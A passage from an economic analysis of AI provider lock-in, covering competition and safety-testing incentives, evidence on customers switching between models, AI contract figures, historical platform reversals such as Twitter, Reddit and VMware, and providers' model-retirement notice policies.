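A provider that can afford safety measures might keep the money instead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole advantage to improve safety because it would lose everything in a disaster. A company that expects to pay for only a small part of the damage has much less reason to invest in safety.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the choice between releasing a product immediately and testing it first. Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period, half of all products are unsafe, and releasing an unsafe one costs the company 1.2 in liability before it withdraws the product. Testing takes one period and always finds the fault. A monopolist that releases immediately expects to lose 0.1 in the first period and earn 0.5 in the second, for a total of 0.4. If it tests first, it expects to earn 0.5, so it tests. But if liability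 is only 0.8, releasing immediately is worth 0.6, and the monopolist skips the test even without competitors.

Lock-in can also start the race to release first. Choi and colleagues list switching costs among the reasons the first company to release a product may keep most of the market. In this example, liability is again 1.2 and there are two companies. Either both products have the same fault or neither has a fault. If both companies release at the same time, they share the market equally. The table shows what each company expects to earn over the two periods.

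| | First company keeps 50% of the market | First company keeps 75% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Both release untested | 0.20 each | 0.20 each |
| Only one releases untested | 0.15 for it, 0.25 for the other | 0.275 for it, 0.125 for the other |

If releasing early brings no lasting advantage, both companies do best by testing. If a company that releases early keeps 75 percent of the market, each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both then get a payoff of 0.20 instead of the 0.25 they would each get if both tested, and the public gets an untested product.

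Lock-in therefore works against safety while a provider is competing for customers, because it gives the provider a reason to hurry, but helps safety once those customers can't easily leave, because the provider has time to be careful. While many customers are still choosing a provider, the pressure to hurry may well be the larger effect. As fewer customers are left to win, the argument that market power makes companies safer becomes stronger, provided that an accident would hurt them badly.

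Economists have also reached different results on how adding competitors beyond the second affects the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Mattias Polborn, each additional firm makes the race more dangerous. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having a second competitor at all, and that further competitors reduce recklessness. So making it easier for customers to move to new providers could increase or reduce the danger, depending on the kind of race.

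### Evidence that would separate the two arguments

The two sides differ mainly over who punishes AI companies and for what. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a regulator punishes companies for harm when there is evidence, and customers supply some of that evidence if they can benefit from it. Lock-in weakens the threat of punishment because it gives customers less reason to come forward. In the race models, a company that delays loses business, while one that cuts corners suffers only if something goes wrong. Lock-in then protects a company that wants to be careful, because its customers are less likely to leave while it takes its time.

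Each account fits some harms better than others. Customers have strong reasons to look for faults that leak their data or embarrass them in public, and lock-in probably makes providers less responsive when customers complain. But customers have little reason to ask for tests of whether a model could help terrorists, and may resent the delay such tests cause. Whether providers keep running those tests probably depends more on pressure from rivals than on pressure from customers.

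The most useful evidence would come from a change that made switching easier without improving any rival's models, such as a regulation requiring providers to let customers export their stored instructions and tests. If Burnat and Davidson are right, customers would then monitor more, and providers would fix more of the faults that hurt customers. If the race argument is right, providers would spend less time testing before release, especially when a rival had just released a stronger model.

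Both could happen at once, so researchers would have to measure different kinds of safety work separately. Testing for harms that fall only on outsiders would be the most revealing kind to measure. If Burnat and Davidson are right, easier switching should leave this testing unchanged, because customers never monitored those harms, whereas the race account implies that providers should cut it back. If providers did more of it, neither account would explain the increase, and customers would presumably care more about the public than both accounts assume.

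Published safety reports would be a poor measure because, in Burnat and Davidson's model, the provider meets the required standard however little mitigation it does. Better measures include the number of days between the end of training and release, the staff and computing power assigned to testing, and the faults that independent researchers find afterwards. Comparing providers with more and less dependent customers could still mislead, because a provider with the best model may have both the most dependent customers and the largest technical lead. The lead, rather than customer dependence, might then explain unusually thorough testing.

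## How hard is it for AI customers to change provider today?

How hard it is to leave an AI provider depends mostly on what the customer buys from it. A company that only sends text to a model and gets answers back can sometimes switch by changing a line of code. A company has much more to replace if its provider also stores its instructions, keeps a memory of its past work and runs agents inside the business. Researchers have measured switching mainly among customers who buy only the model, so they know least about those who are probably most dependent on their provider.

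### What a customer would have to rebuild

The lowest layer is the bare model, which customers reach through an API. Routing software can translate requests into each provider's format, so switching takes little programming. The customer still has to test the new model and rewrite instructions it had adjusted for the old one. A customer that fine-tuned a closed model also has to leave that version behind and train another.

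Changing provider can also mean replacing the product built around the model, such as a coding agent or a chat assistant with access to company files. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra, describes how Claude's products keep projects, a memory and "Skills", which are reusable instructions and scripts. Customers can probably take much of this with them. The code a coding agent writes usually sits in the customer's own files, and Skills are mostly text. Connectors to other software may also carry over if they use the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for linking AI systems to outside tools and data, and the new product supports it. Memory is harder to move, and staff have to learn a new product.

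The top layer is an agent built into the customer's workflows. With Claude Managed Agents, a service still in beta, the customer chooses the model, instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic supplies the environment where the agent works with files, runs code and keeps track of long tasks. A customer that leaves has to build or rent another environment, give the new agent access to the same systems, and check that it handles unusual cases as well as the old one did. The customer may also have reorganised its staff around the old agent.

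| What the customer uses | What it can usually take along | What it has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Model reached through an API | Its own software, data and basic instructions | Finely adjusted instructions, quality tests, any fine-tuned model |
| Product such as a coding agent | Code, documents, connectors that use a shared standard | Memory, settings, staff's skill with the product |
| Agent embedded in workflows | The company's underlying data | The agent's working environment, permissions and accumulated knowledge, and the procedures around it |

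### How freely customers move between models

The most detailed data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) uses these data to document frequent turnover among the leading models. It also finds that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with comparable benchmark scores.

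An earlier working paper of the same name, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), shows how fast the turnover was. In December 2025, the ten most popular models handled around 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

Because the market was growing fast, however, changes in market share can exaggerate how much customers switched. If provider A handles all 100 units of traffic and new customers then bring another 200 units to provider B, A's share falls from 100 to 33 percent even though none of its customers left. Something similar may have happened in August 2025, when xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. xAI took a large share of the market from Google and Anthropic, but Demirer and colleagues found that the model did not immediately draw usage away from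 other models. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly replaced older Sonnet models, so many developers seem to have upgraded without leaving their provider.

Closed models handled most of OpenRouter's traffic throughout 2025, even though customers who cared only about price and benchmark scores would have chosen open models. Benchmarks may miss quality differences that matter to customers, or customers may worry about privacy and support. Either way, customers don't treat models with similar scores as equivalent.

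Many customers don't choose the cheapest provider, even when the model is identical. In late 2025, at least ten providers offered each of 14 open models on OpenRouter. The working paper compares day-to-day price differences between providers running the same model and estimates a price elasticity just above one, meaning that a provider that cuts its price by 10 percent sees its traffic for that model rise by slightly more than 10 percent. If all customers went to the cheapest provider, the response would be many times larger.

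That estimate is preliminary. It captures only immediate reactions, the suppliers also differ in speed and reliability, and the researchers could not fully correct for the effect of demand on prices. But it suggests that customers who could easily switch often don't do so for a small saving.

Some OpenRouter users also stay with a model for a long time. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic and found groups of early users who kept using a model far longer than later arrivals did. The team attributes this to a good fit between the model and the users' needs, which is plausible because OpenRouter makes it easy to select another model. But these users may also have stayed to avoid retesting their software, and records of their requests don't show why they stayed.

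OpenRouter's data probably understate lock-in elsewhere. The service handles the differences between providers' APIs, so its users avoid part of the work of switching. It also attracts developers who want to keep their options open. Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as disproportionately young and startup-oriented. A bank that has fine-tuned a provider's model and signed a three-year contract with that provider would have little reason to use OpenRouter. The data also end in 2025, before the release of several products that could make customers more dependent.

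### What it costs to move a long conversation

When a user adds a message to a conversation, the model has to receive the whole conversation again. Providers temporarily store text they have already processed in a cache and charge much less for it. A new provider has not processed the conversation before, so it charges full price for the entire history.

In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of switching providers with the cost of staying. They sent the same conversation histories to DeepSeek, which had them cached, and to a Qwen model from Alibaba, which did not. With a history of 10,000 tokens, the first message to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as another message to DeepSeek. With 200,000 tokens, it cost about 26 times as much.

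The amounts were tiny, though. At the paper's listed prices, continuing the 200,000-token history with DeepSeek would have cost about a tenth of a US cent, and moving it to Qwen would have cost 3 cents. Resending it to DeepSeek without a cache would have cost nearly 6 cents, more than moving to Qwen, because Qwen charged less for new text.

A customer who moves loses the discount on text that the old provider has already processed. If the old provider has cleared its cache, for instance because the customer took a long break, the discount is already gone and moving may be cheaper than staying.

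Moving conversations to a new provider costs more if the new model is expensive, but most businesses could still afford it. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so sending it a 200,000-token conversation without a cache costs $2. A firm moving 10,000 conversations of that length would pay $20,000 once. It could avoid most of this cost by finishing old conversations with the old provider and starting only new ones with the new provider.

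Lu and colleagues tested only two inexpensive models, so other pairs could give very different multiples. Customers also can't compare providers by price per token alone, because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Qwen produced roughly 1.4 times as many as DeepSeek. At that ratio, if Qwen's provider charged 20 percent less per token, the same text would still cost about 12 percent more.

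Shortening a history before moving it would save money, but how safe that is depends on the task. When Lu and colleagues compressed irrelevant parts of legal contracts, the quality of the model's answers barely changed. In their tests on synthetic records of agents' work, deleting any single early observation cut the success rate from 100 percent to almost zero. An agent halfway through a long task may therefore need its complete record, which the customer can move only if the old provider allows a full export.

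### Customers who use more than one provider

The working paper by Demirer and colleagues also uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent to about 50 percent. Most of these firms still sent over 90 percent of their traffic to a single model. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models often got both from the same developer.

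Demirer and colleagues interpret the pattern as experimentation rather than lasting reliance on several models. But a second provider can make it easier for a firm to leave its main one, even if the second handles only 5 percent of the firm's traffic. The firm has already connected its software to the second provider and seen how well the model works, so it can switch faster than a firm with only one provider, and its threat to leave is more believable.

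Individual users seem even less attached to a provider. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Of 170 active users, 82.4 percent had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months, and 53 percent had used at least three. The paper concludes that switching costs are negligible.

The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and tried Gemini once counts as using two assistants. About four-fifths of respondents used AI daily and software developers were the largest occupational group, so we can infer little about ordinary users from the sample. Respondents who had started with ChatGPT also rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. The difference is a sign of attachment and may partly reflect habit.

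### Why providers want to make leaving harder

In the August 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that easy switching gives providers a strong reason to make it harder. At least three companies produce leading models that perform similarly, and customers can see this from public benchmarks. The companies have similar costs and can change their prices freely. In theory, price competition should then push the price of a token down to the cost of producing one more, leaving nothing to pay for the original investment.

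Narayanan and Kapur put that investment at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion over five years would take $800 billion of profit a year. At a 5 percent margin, that would require $16 trillion in annual revenue, more than any plausible volume of cheap tokens would bring in. They therefore expect providers to look for higher margins in products that customers find harder to replace.

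Providers can make switching harder by storing a customer's documents, workflows and AI memory, or by offering discounts in return for long contracts. Google and Microsoft can bundle AI with office software that companies already pay for. Users can also become attached to a model's personality, as the protests showed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

Agents that work like employees could create the strongest lock-in. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. An agent working with every team would pick up knowledge that nobody in the company had written down. Unless the customer could transfer that knowledge, they argue, the agent would become a digital employee that "effectively cannot be fired".

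Routing tools and similar benchmark scores support Narayanan and Kapur's premise that models are interchangeable more than customers' behaviour does. Customers pay around ten times as much for closed models as for open ones with similar scores. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was also 1.72 times what it spent on computing infrastructure, according to Sacra, though that was down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Narayanan and Kapur would reply that they are describing a later, more mature market, and that today's shortage of computing capacity is temporary.

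They also acknowledge that the plan could fail. Much of the data that would tie a company to its AI provider sits in systems run by other firms, such as Salesforce and SAP. Open standards could make the software that coordinates agents easy to replace. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots was unsuccessful. Experienced corporate buyers will also ask for portability before they sign a contract. The essay is more convincing about why providers want lock-in than about how much they have achieved.

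Investors also want switching to be hard. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says one of Anthropic's main hurdles is becoming so deeply integrated into its customers' businesses that it would be "almost impossible to switch". He evidently thinks Anthropic hasn't achieved this yet.

### Contracts, renewals and departures

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing supports that view. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that contracts let customers reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to move customers onto multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that require a minimum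 spend in exchange for cheaper tokens.

These contracts still cover a small part of Anthropic's business. According to Sacra, customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future revenue at the end of June and $13.8 billion at the end of September. The September figure is less than Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter alone. Contracted revenue also grew more slowly over those three months than quarterly revenue did, at 28 percent compared with 47 percent.

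Sacra also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much in total, counting those who left as spending nothing. This doesn't prove that customers are loyal, because rapid growth can hide many departures. If ten customers spent $1 million each, then five left and the other five increased their spending to $18 million each, net revenue retention would still be 900 percent.

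Large customers seem to be bargaining. The Information's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* describes big companies renegotiating annual contracts with model developers, which gives them a regular chance to reduce their commitment. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relays reporting based on accounts from managers at three software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and so can compare the two companies' discounts directly. These reports come from a handful of customers, though, and don't establish how common such bargaining is.

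Documented departures are rarer. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Besanson's model explains why a developer might not want to depend on a provider that competes with it. Spellbook's move shows that a company can shift much of its model spending to another provider even when AI models are central to its product.

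Changes in providers' total customer numbers and revenue are harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business customers in April, citing data from the payments company Ramp. But a firm can start paying Anthropic without leaving OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Price cuts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by an estimated $600 million, so the slowdown doesn't show how many customers moved.

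### Who is locked in now

Most people who use chat assistants, and most developers who use a bare model through an API, are not locked in. They may have good reasons to stay, but switching is usually easy enough to be worthwhile if a rival is clearly better or cheaper. Having to switch at short notice can still hurt developers of large applications, even if they have several providers to choose from.

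Companies with minimum-spend contracts are partly tied to their provider until those contracts end. They can send additional work to a rival, but they save nothing by moving work they have already committed to pay for. Companies with fine-tuned closed models face a more lasting obstacle, because they have to repeat the training and testing with a new provider.

The most dependent customers are probably those whose provider runs agents across many of their systems and keeps the record of what those agents have done. There appear to be no published measurements of what it costs to replace such an agent, and the services are so new that few customers can have tried. The number of customers this dependent is probably still small, but it seems likely to grow as providers sell more of these services, unless large buyers insist on being able to take the agents' records and instructions with them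 when they switch.

A company can also become dependent on AI without depending on any one provider. Narayanan and Kapur warn that staff may lose the ability to do the work unaided. The company could still punish a provider for breaking a promise by moving to a rival, but stopping its use of AI altogether would be much harder. Switching would therefore offer little protection if all the leading providers weakened the same promise.

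## What did earlier platforms do once developers depended on them?

So far there are few cases of an AI provider changing the terms for customers who couldn't leave, but older platforms have a longer record. Twitter, Reddit, Facebook, Google Maps, VMware and WhatsApp each withdrew or repriced something that others relied on. These cases are well known because people complained loudly, so they can show how reversals happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

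### Twitter: from a cap to a cut-off

In its early years, Twitter let outside programmers read and post tweets through a free API. Some of them built clients, apps that people could use instead of Twitter's own. Twitter tolerated this without saying for how long, and in early 2011 it advised developers to stop building apps that copied its main product.

In August 2012 Twitter turned this advice into a limit. New clients would need permission to exceed 100,000 users, and clients already above that number could at most double in size (Twitter, 2012). Developers would have six months to adapt to the new version of the API. After complaints, Twitter said the cap applied only to a "small set of clients" that reproduced its core service, according to The Next Web's *Twitter releases API V1.1* (2012). Developers of those clients could now sell to only a fixed number of users, and Red Sweater's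 *Twitter's Token Rush* (2012) predicted that each user slot would become more valuable.

In the same announcement, Twitter promised not to shut down clients that were already over the limit, provided they followed its rules. It kept that promise for ten years. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in January 2023 Twitter cut off the main clients without warning, then rewrote its rules to ban them.

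Free access for everyone else ended soon afterwards. On 2 February 2023 Twitter said it would stop supporting the free API on 9 February, and Daring Fireball's *Twitter Is Turning Off All Free Access to Their APIs Next Week* (2023) noted that the company couldn't yet say what the replacement would cost. Musk said he wanted to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators", as Hendrix (2023) reported in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*. Twitter missed the deadline, then published the new prices in late March and said it would withdraw the old access over the following 30 days.

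Academic researchers lost the most. *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) reports that they had published more than 17,500 papers based on Twitter data since 2020. The new basic plan cost $100 a month and let them collect 10,000 tweets. Nieman Lab calculated that this was 0.3 percent of what they could previously collect for free in a day, which implies an old daily limit of over 3 million. Larger plans cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. Later in 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers and counted 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Researchers with disrupted projects were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't show what share of all Twitter research ended. The company did not reverse the change, and in 2024 it doubled the price of the basic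 plan.

### Reddit: what developers heard in January and paid in July

Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion forums, had offered its API for free since 2008. It didn't launch its own purpose-built phone app until 2016, so many of its most active users were already attached to outside developers' apps. One of these, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users by May 2023.

Christian Selig, who made the Reddit app Apollo, says Reddit told him in late January 2023 that it had no plans to change the API that year, and perhaps not for years afterwards. This was a private remark about plans, not a public commitment, but he was selling annual subscriptions at the time. On 18 April Reddit announced that heavy users of the API would have to pay. It told developers the price about six weeks later, a month before charging began on 1 July.

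Reddit's price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so its bill would have been roughly $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. Selig would have paid Reddit $12,000 for 50 million requests. He was paying the image-hosting site Imgur $166 for the same number, according to his account in *Reddit to Charge for API* (2023).

The fee came to less than $2 a month for each of Apollo's daily users, and some of them would surely have paid it. But many used the app for free, and others had already paid for a year. MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Shutting Down After Today* (2023) explains that Selig couldn't raise enough monthly revenue in the time Reddit allowed. He expected to refund subscribers about $250,000. Michigan Public (2023) reported that four of the most popular apps, including Apollo, were closing. A few others survived by charging for subscriptions,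 so the short notice may have done as much damage as the price.

Reddit had reasons to charge. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said outside apps cost the company almost $10 million in infrastructure, a figure repeated in Nordic APIs' *Everything You Need To Know About the Reddit API Changes*. AI companies were training models on Reddit's discussions for free, and Quartz noted that the fees would bring in revenue ahead of a planned stock market listing. Reddit was not responding to misconduct by Apollo. Its representative told Selig, in a call he transcribed, that the company had "absolutely sanctioned" his free use for years and was now changing its perspective.

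Thousands of forums closed in protest, but Reddit lost little by refusing to back down. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) followed 9,125 people who had posted in forums devoted to six of the apps. The average number active each day was 22 percent lower in the four months after July 2023 than in the four months before June. About 45 percent of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so. Yet there was no visible effect on activity in the ten large forums these people used most.

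The 22 percent figure probably overstates how many app users left because of the shutdown. People who post in a forum about an app probably care more about it than most users do, and about six people a day in the sample were already making their last comment before the change. The result does show that switching was much easier for users than for Selig. Users could install Reddit's own app and keep the same discussions, but Selig could not connect Apollo to another service that had them.

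During the dispute, Reddit said that 98 percent of apps would keep free access, and promised the same for moderators' tools and bots (Fortune, 2023). Moderators are the volunteers who run the forums, and many use bots to remove spam. Reddit's promise lasted about three years. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it would "continue to support limited public API access", but on 30 September it announced that public access would end altogether in March 2027.

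Moderators' bots now have to move to Reddit's own developer platform. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to do so, and that Reddit is offering $1,000 to each eligible one that completes the move. The $1 million fund is enough for 1,000 of them. Developers have at least five months to prepare, much longer than in 2023, but on 12 January Reddit will start cutting off those who haven't registered. People who followed Reddit through RSS, a format that lets a news reader check a site for new posts, had six weeks and got no replacement unless they were moderators.

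### Facebook: opening the platform and closing it again

In May 2007 Facebook invited outside developers to build applications inside its site and treated those applications nearly the same as its own features. An application could spread from friend to friend by using Facebook's record of who knew whom. Some companies grew almost entirely this way. Zynga, which made the game FarmVille, earned nearly all its revenue through Facebook in 2011 and accounted for 12 percent of Facebook's.

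Facebook started by restricting companies it saw as competitors. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, a Facebook executive proposed blocking it from finding users' Facebook friends. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied "Yup, go for it", according to emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018.

In April 2014 Facebook announced a much broader change. Apps would lose access to data about a user's friends unless those friends also used the app. New apps had to comply at once, and existing ones had a year. The developer Six4Three, whose app searched friends' photos for swimsuit pictures, sued over the $250,000 it said it had invested. The published emails also showed that Facebook had discussed or granted special access for some larger companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, so the change hurt developers without bargaining power more.

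This reversal also protected people who had never agreed to share their data. A personality quiz had used the old access to gather data on up to 87 million people for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and most of them were friends of people who took the quiz. Keeping the platform open, as developers expected, would have left those friends exposed. An AI provider faces the same conflict when it withdraws a dangerous model that developers depend on.

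### Google Maps: a price fourteen times higher

Google let websites embed its maps for free from 2005. In 2011 it introduced a limit on free use, with a charge of $4 per 1,000 map loads above it. Foursquare, a location-sharing app, and several other well-known customers soon moved to OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. Google cut the price to 50 cents in June 2012, when it was losing these customers, though their departures weren't necessarily the reason.

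By 2018, many websites, from shops to hobby projects, used Google's maps. On 2 May that year, Google announced a new price of $7 per 1,000 map loads, fourteen times the old one. It also replaced the free allowance of 25,000 loads a day with a monthly credit of $200, enough for about 28,500 loads. A site with 100,000 loads spread evenly over a month had paid nothing before and would now pay $500.

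Google postponed the start of charging from June to 16 July, which gave customers 75 days' notice. The change most affected sites with many visitors and little revenue per visitor. It was costly, but it did not break a promise, because Google had never promised to keep the old price. Google kept the $7 price, and in 2025 it replaced the credit with a separate free allowance for each product.

### VMware: a permanent licence without permanent support

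VMware's software lets one physical server run many virtual ones, and large companies have built their data centres around it. Many bought perpetual licences, which allowed them to use a version of the software forever, and paid separately each year for updates and technical support. An old version without security updates soon becomes risky to run, so a perpetual licence is worth much less if the customer can't renew support.

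The chip and software company Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023. Less than three weeks later it stopped selling perpetual licences and ended support renewals for customers who had them. Customers who wanted updates after their support contracts ended had to subscribe, usually to a bundle with more products than they had bought before.

The telecoms company AT&T, which ran about 75,000 virtual machines on VMware, sued Broadcom in 2024. It said its contract gave it the right to renew support and that Broadcom's new offer would raise its annual cost by 1,050 percent. In an email filed in the case, an AT&T executive estimated that moving off VMware would cost $40 million to $50 million. The companies settled within months on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Broadcom had breached the contract.

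Broadcom left the perpetual licences in force but withdrew the service that made them useful. It also kept most of the large customers it was focused on. In September 2025 it said that more than 90 percent of its 10,000 largest VMware customers had bought the main subscription bundle. That figure leaves out smaller customers, and some of those who subscribed may still be moving elsewhere gradually.

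### WhatsApp: a free service and a weaker promise

WhatsApp had over 450 million monthly users when Facebook agreed to buy it in February 2014, and 70 percent of them used it on any given day, according to TechRadar. A messaging app is hard to leave because a user's contacts have to leave too. In a post reproduced by NDTV, WhatsApp told users that "nothing" would change for them and that no ads would interrupt their communication.

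The following month, after press speculation about user data, WhatsApp assured users in *Setting the record straight* that "our principles will not change". It said the app did not collect data such as names and locations, but only that the company had "no plans" to start. In April 2014 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, responded to these assurances by warning both companies that they would need users' active consent before materially changing how they used data already collected.

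In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the advertising use, but new users could not opt out. WhatsApp had dropped its annual fee of about a dollar earlier that year, so users got a cheaper service with weaker privacy. Pricing models of lock-in allow for this combination.

WhatsApp did better on other assurances. By April 2016 it had encrypted all messages so that neither it nor Facebook could read them. It kept ads out of the app until 2025, then put them in a tab separate from private conversations.

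The European Commission did fine Facebook €110 million, but for misleading the regulator rather than for disappointing users. Facebook had told the Commission in 2014 that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. The Commission later found that this was already possible at the time and that Facebook's staff knew it (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The purchase stood because the Commission had also assessed what would happen if matching were possible. The maximum fine would have been about twice as large, according to Agence Europe. Even that would have been little more than 1 percent of the $19 billion Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp.

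### Companies that kept old software working

Stripe, which processes online payments, has changed its API without forcing customers to upgrade. It labels each incompatible version with a date and keeps each customer on the version they started with until they choose to change. When software built for an older version sends a request, Stripe prepares the reply in the newest format and then converts it back to the older one, undoing one change at a time. In 2017 Stripe's engineers wrote that they had made nearly 100 incompatible changes in six years and still supported every version since 2011.

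Stripe profits from this because it takes a share of each payment, and a shop that has to rewrite its payment code might compare other providers before doing so.

Microsoft went further to keep old programs working on Windows. The original SimCity, a popular game, had a bug that made it read memory it had already released, which happened to be harmless on older systems. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft programmer, says Windows 95 had code that detected SimCity and delayed reusing the memory. Many programs from the 1990s still run on current versions of Windows, although Microsoft eventually dropped support for the oldest kind.

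Microsoft benefited from this care because customers would upgrade Windows if their programs still worked, and developers could expect their work to last. It also made customers more dependent. In a 1997 memo that the European Commission later quoted, a Microsoft manager told Bill Gates that the cost of switching had given customers the patience to stay through the company's mistakes. But Microsoft didn't keep every commitment, and the Commission later fined it for breaking one about web browsers.

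AI providers would find it harder to copy Stripe, which supports its old versions with small pieces of code that translate the output of a single current system. An old AI model has to run as a separate system on expensive chips, and no simple translation can make a new model behave exactly like the old one. Keeping an old model available therefore costs a provider much more, especially when chips are scarce.

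### What recurs, and how closely it resembles AI

| Change | Notice | New owner within the previous three years | Affected developers competed with the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter caps clients, 2012 | 6 months to migrate | No | Yes |
| Facebook withdraws friends' data, 2014 | 1 year for existing apps | No | Some |
| WhatsApp shares data, 2016 | 30 days to opt out | Yes | No |
| Google raises map prices, 2018 | 75 days | No | No |
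| Twitter cuts off clients, 2023 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Twitter ends free access, 2023 | 1 week, later extended | Yes | Few |
| Reddit charges apps, 2023 | 1 month after giving the price | No | Yes |
| VMware ends perpetual licences, 2023 | None for new sales | Yes | No |

Platforms gave developers the shortest notice of changes after they were sold. A buyer has to earn back the purchase price and didn't make the old promises. Eight well-known changes are too few to establish a rule, though, and Reddit gave developers only a month's notice without having a new owner, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

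In nearly every case the platform stood to gain revenue. Free access became more expensive for Reddit once AI companies were willing to pay for text, because it was giving away something it could now sell. Economists would expect companies to break promises when keeping them becomes more expensive. Rivalry mattered mostly in the cases of Vine and the outside apps for using Twitter and Reddit. Both platforms sell advertising, and people who used those apps spent their time on screens the platforms didn't control. Besanson's model, in which a provider starts open and closes later, fits these cases well.

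WhatsApp, Facebook and Reddit all made their changes while they were still attracting users, although the simplest theory of reputation would suggest that growth protects the people affected. At Facebook and Reddit, the newcomers were ordinary users, and most had no reason to care how the company had treated developers. A growing platform can disappoint a small group and still grow if the people it wants to attract belong to a different group.

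No study appears to have chosen a set of platforms before looking at what happened to them, and then counted how many kept their promises. Such a study could, for instance, take every company that offered a public API in 2010. The examples of Stripe and Windows don't correct the bias towards failures, because they are famous for their stability. Platforms also sometimes back down under pressure, as the game-engine company Unity did over a new fee in 2023.

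Developers who use AI models have two advantages over those who built on Twitter and Reddit. Most pay for what they use, so the provider loses revenue when they leave, and they can usually find a similar model at another company. Selig could not credibly threaten to leave Reddit, because his app, Apollo, paid Reddit nothing and had no use without it. Start-ups whose products compete with an AI provider's own apps are closer to his position, though they can still buy a model elsewhere.

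VMware's customers are a closer match for large companies that let one provider's agents run throughout their systems. They were paying, had lawyers and could choose among rival products, but replacing the software would have taken years of work. Broadcom could raise the price sharply because even a customer as large as AT&T still needed support while it planned to leave.

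## Have AI providers kept their promises about access, notice and price?

Most AI providers say how much notice they will give before retiring a model, whereas Reddit never told developers how much warning they would get before it changed its terms. Anyone can check the dates, and providers have usually given the notice they promised, although OpenAI and the French developer Mistral each appear to have fallen short at least once. Providers had made no promises about many of the changes that angered customers most.

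### How much notice providers promise

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compares the documents that five model developers had published by late October 2026. Mistral promises six months' notice before retiring its established models, the same as OpenAI, while Google states no minimum notice period for stable versions of its Gemini models. Google Cloud lists a retirement date for each of these versions, but in autumn 2026 Google deprecated an image model without saying when it would shut it down.

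Customers who rent models through a cloud company get that company's notice period instead. A 2025 version of Microsoft's policy promised 60 days, but Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model sooner if it finds a security or compliance problem. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promises longer notice in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* for models launched on its Bedrock service before 7 September 2026. For models launched since then, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the notice period model by model.

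| Provider | Minimum notice for established models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised and image models, about 2 weeks for previews |
| Mistral | 6 months | 1 month for other models |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Tentative "not sooner than" date for each current model |
| Google | None stated | 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft (2025 policy) | 60 days | 30 days for previews |
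| Amazon, older models | 6 months | At least 12 months' availability in total |
| Amazon, newer models | 6 months or 45 days | Most get 6 months |

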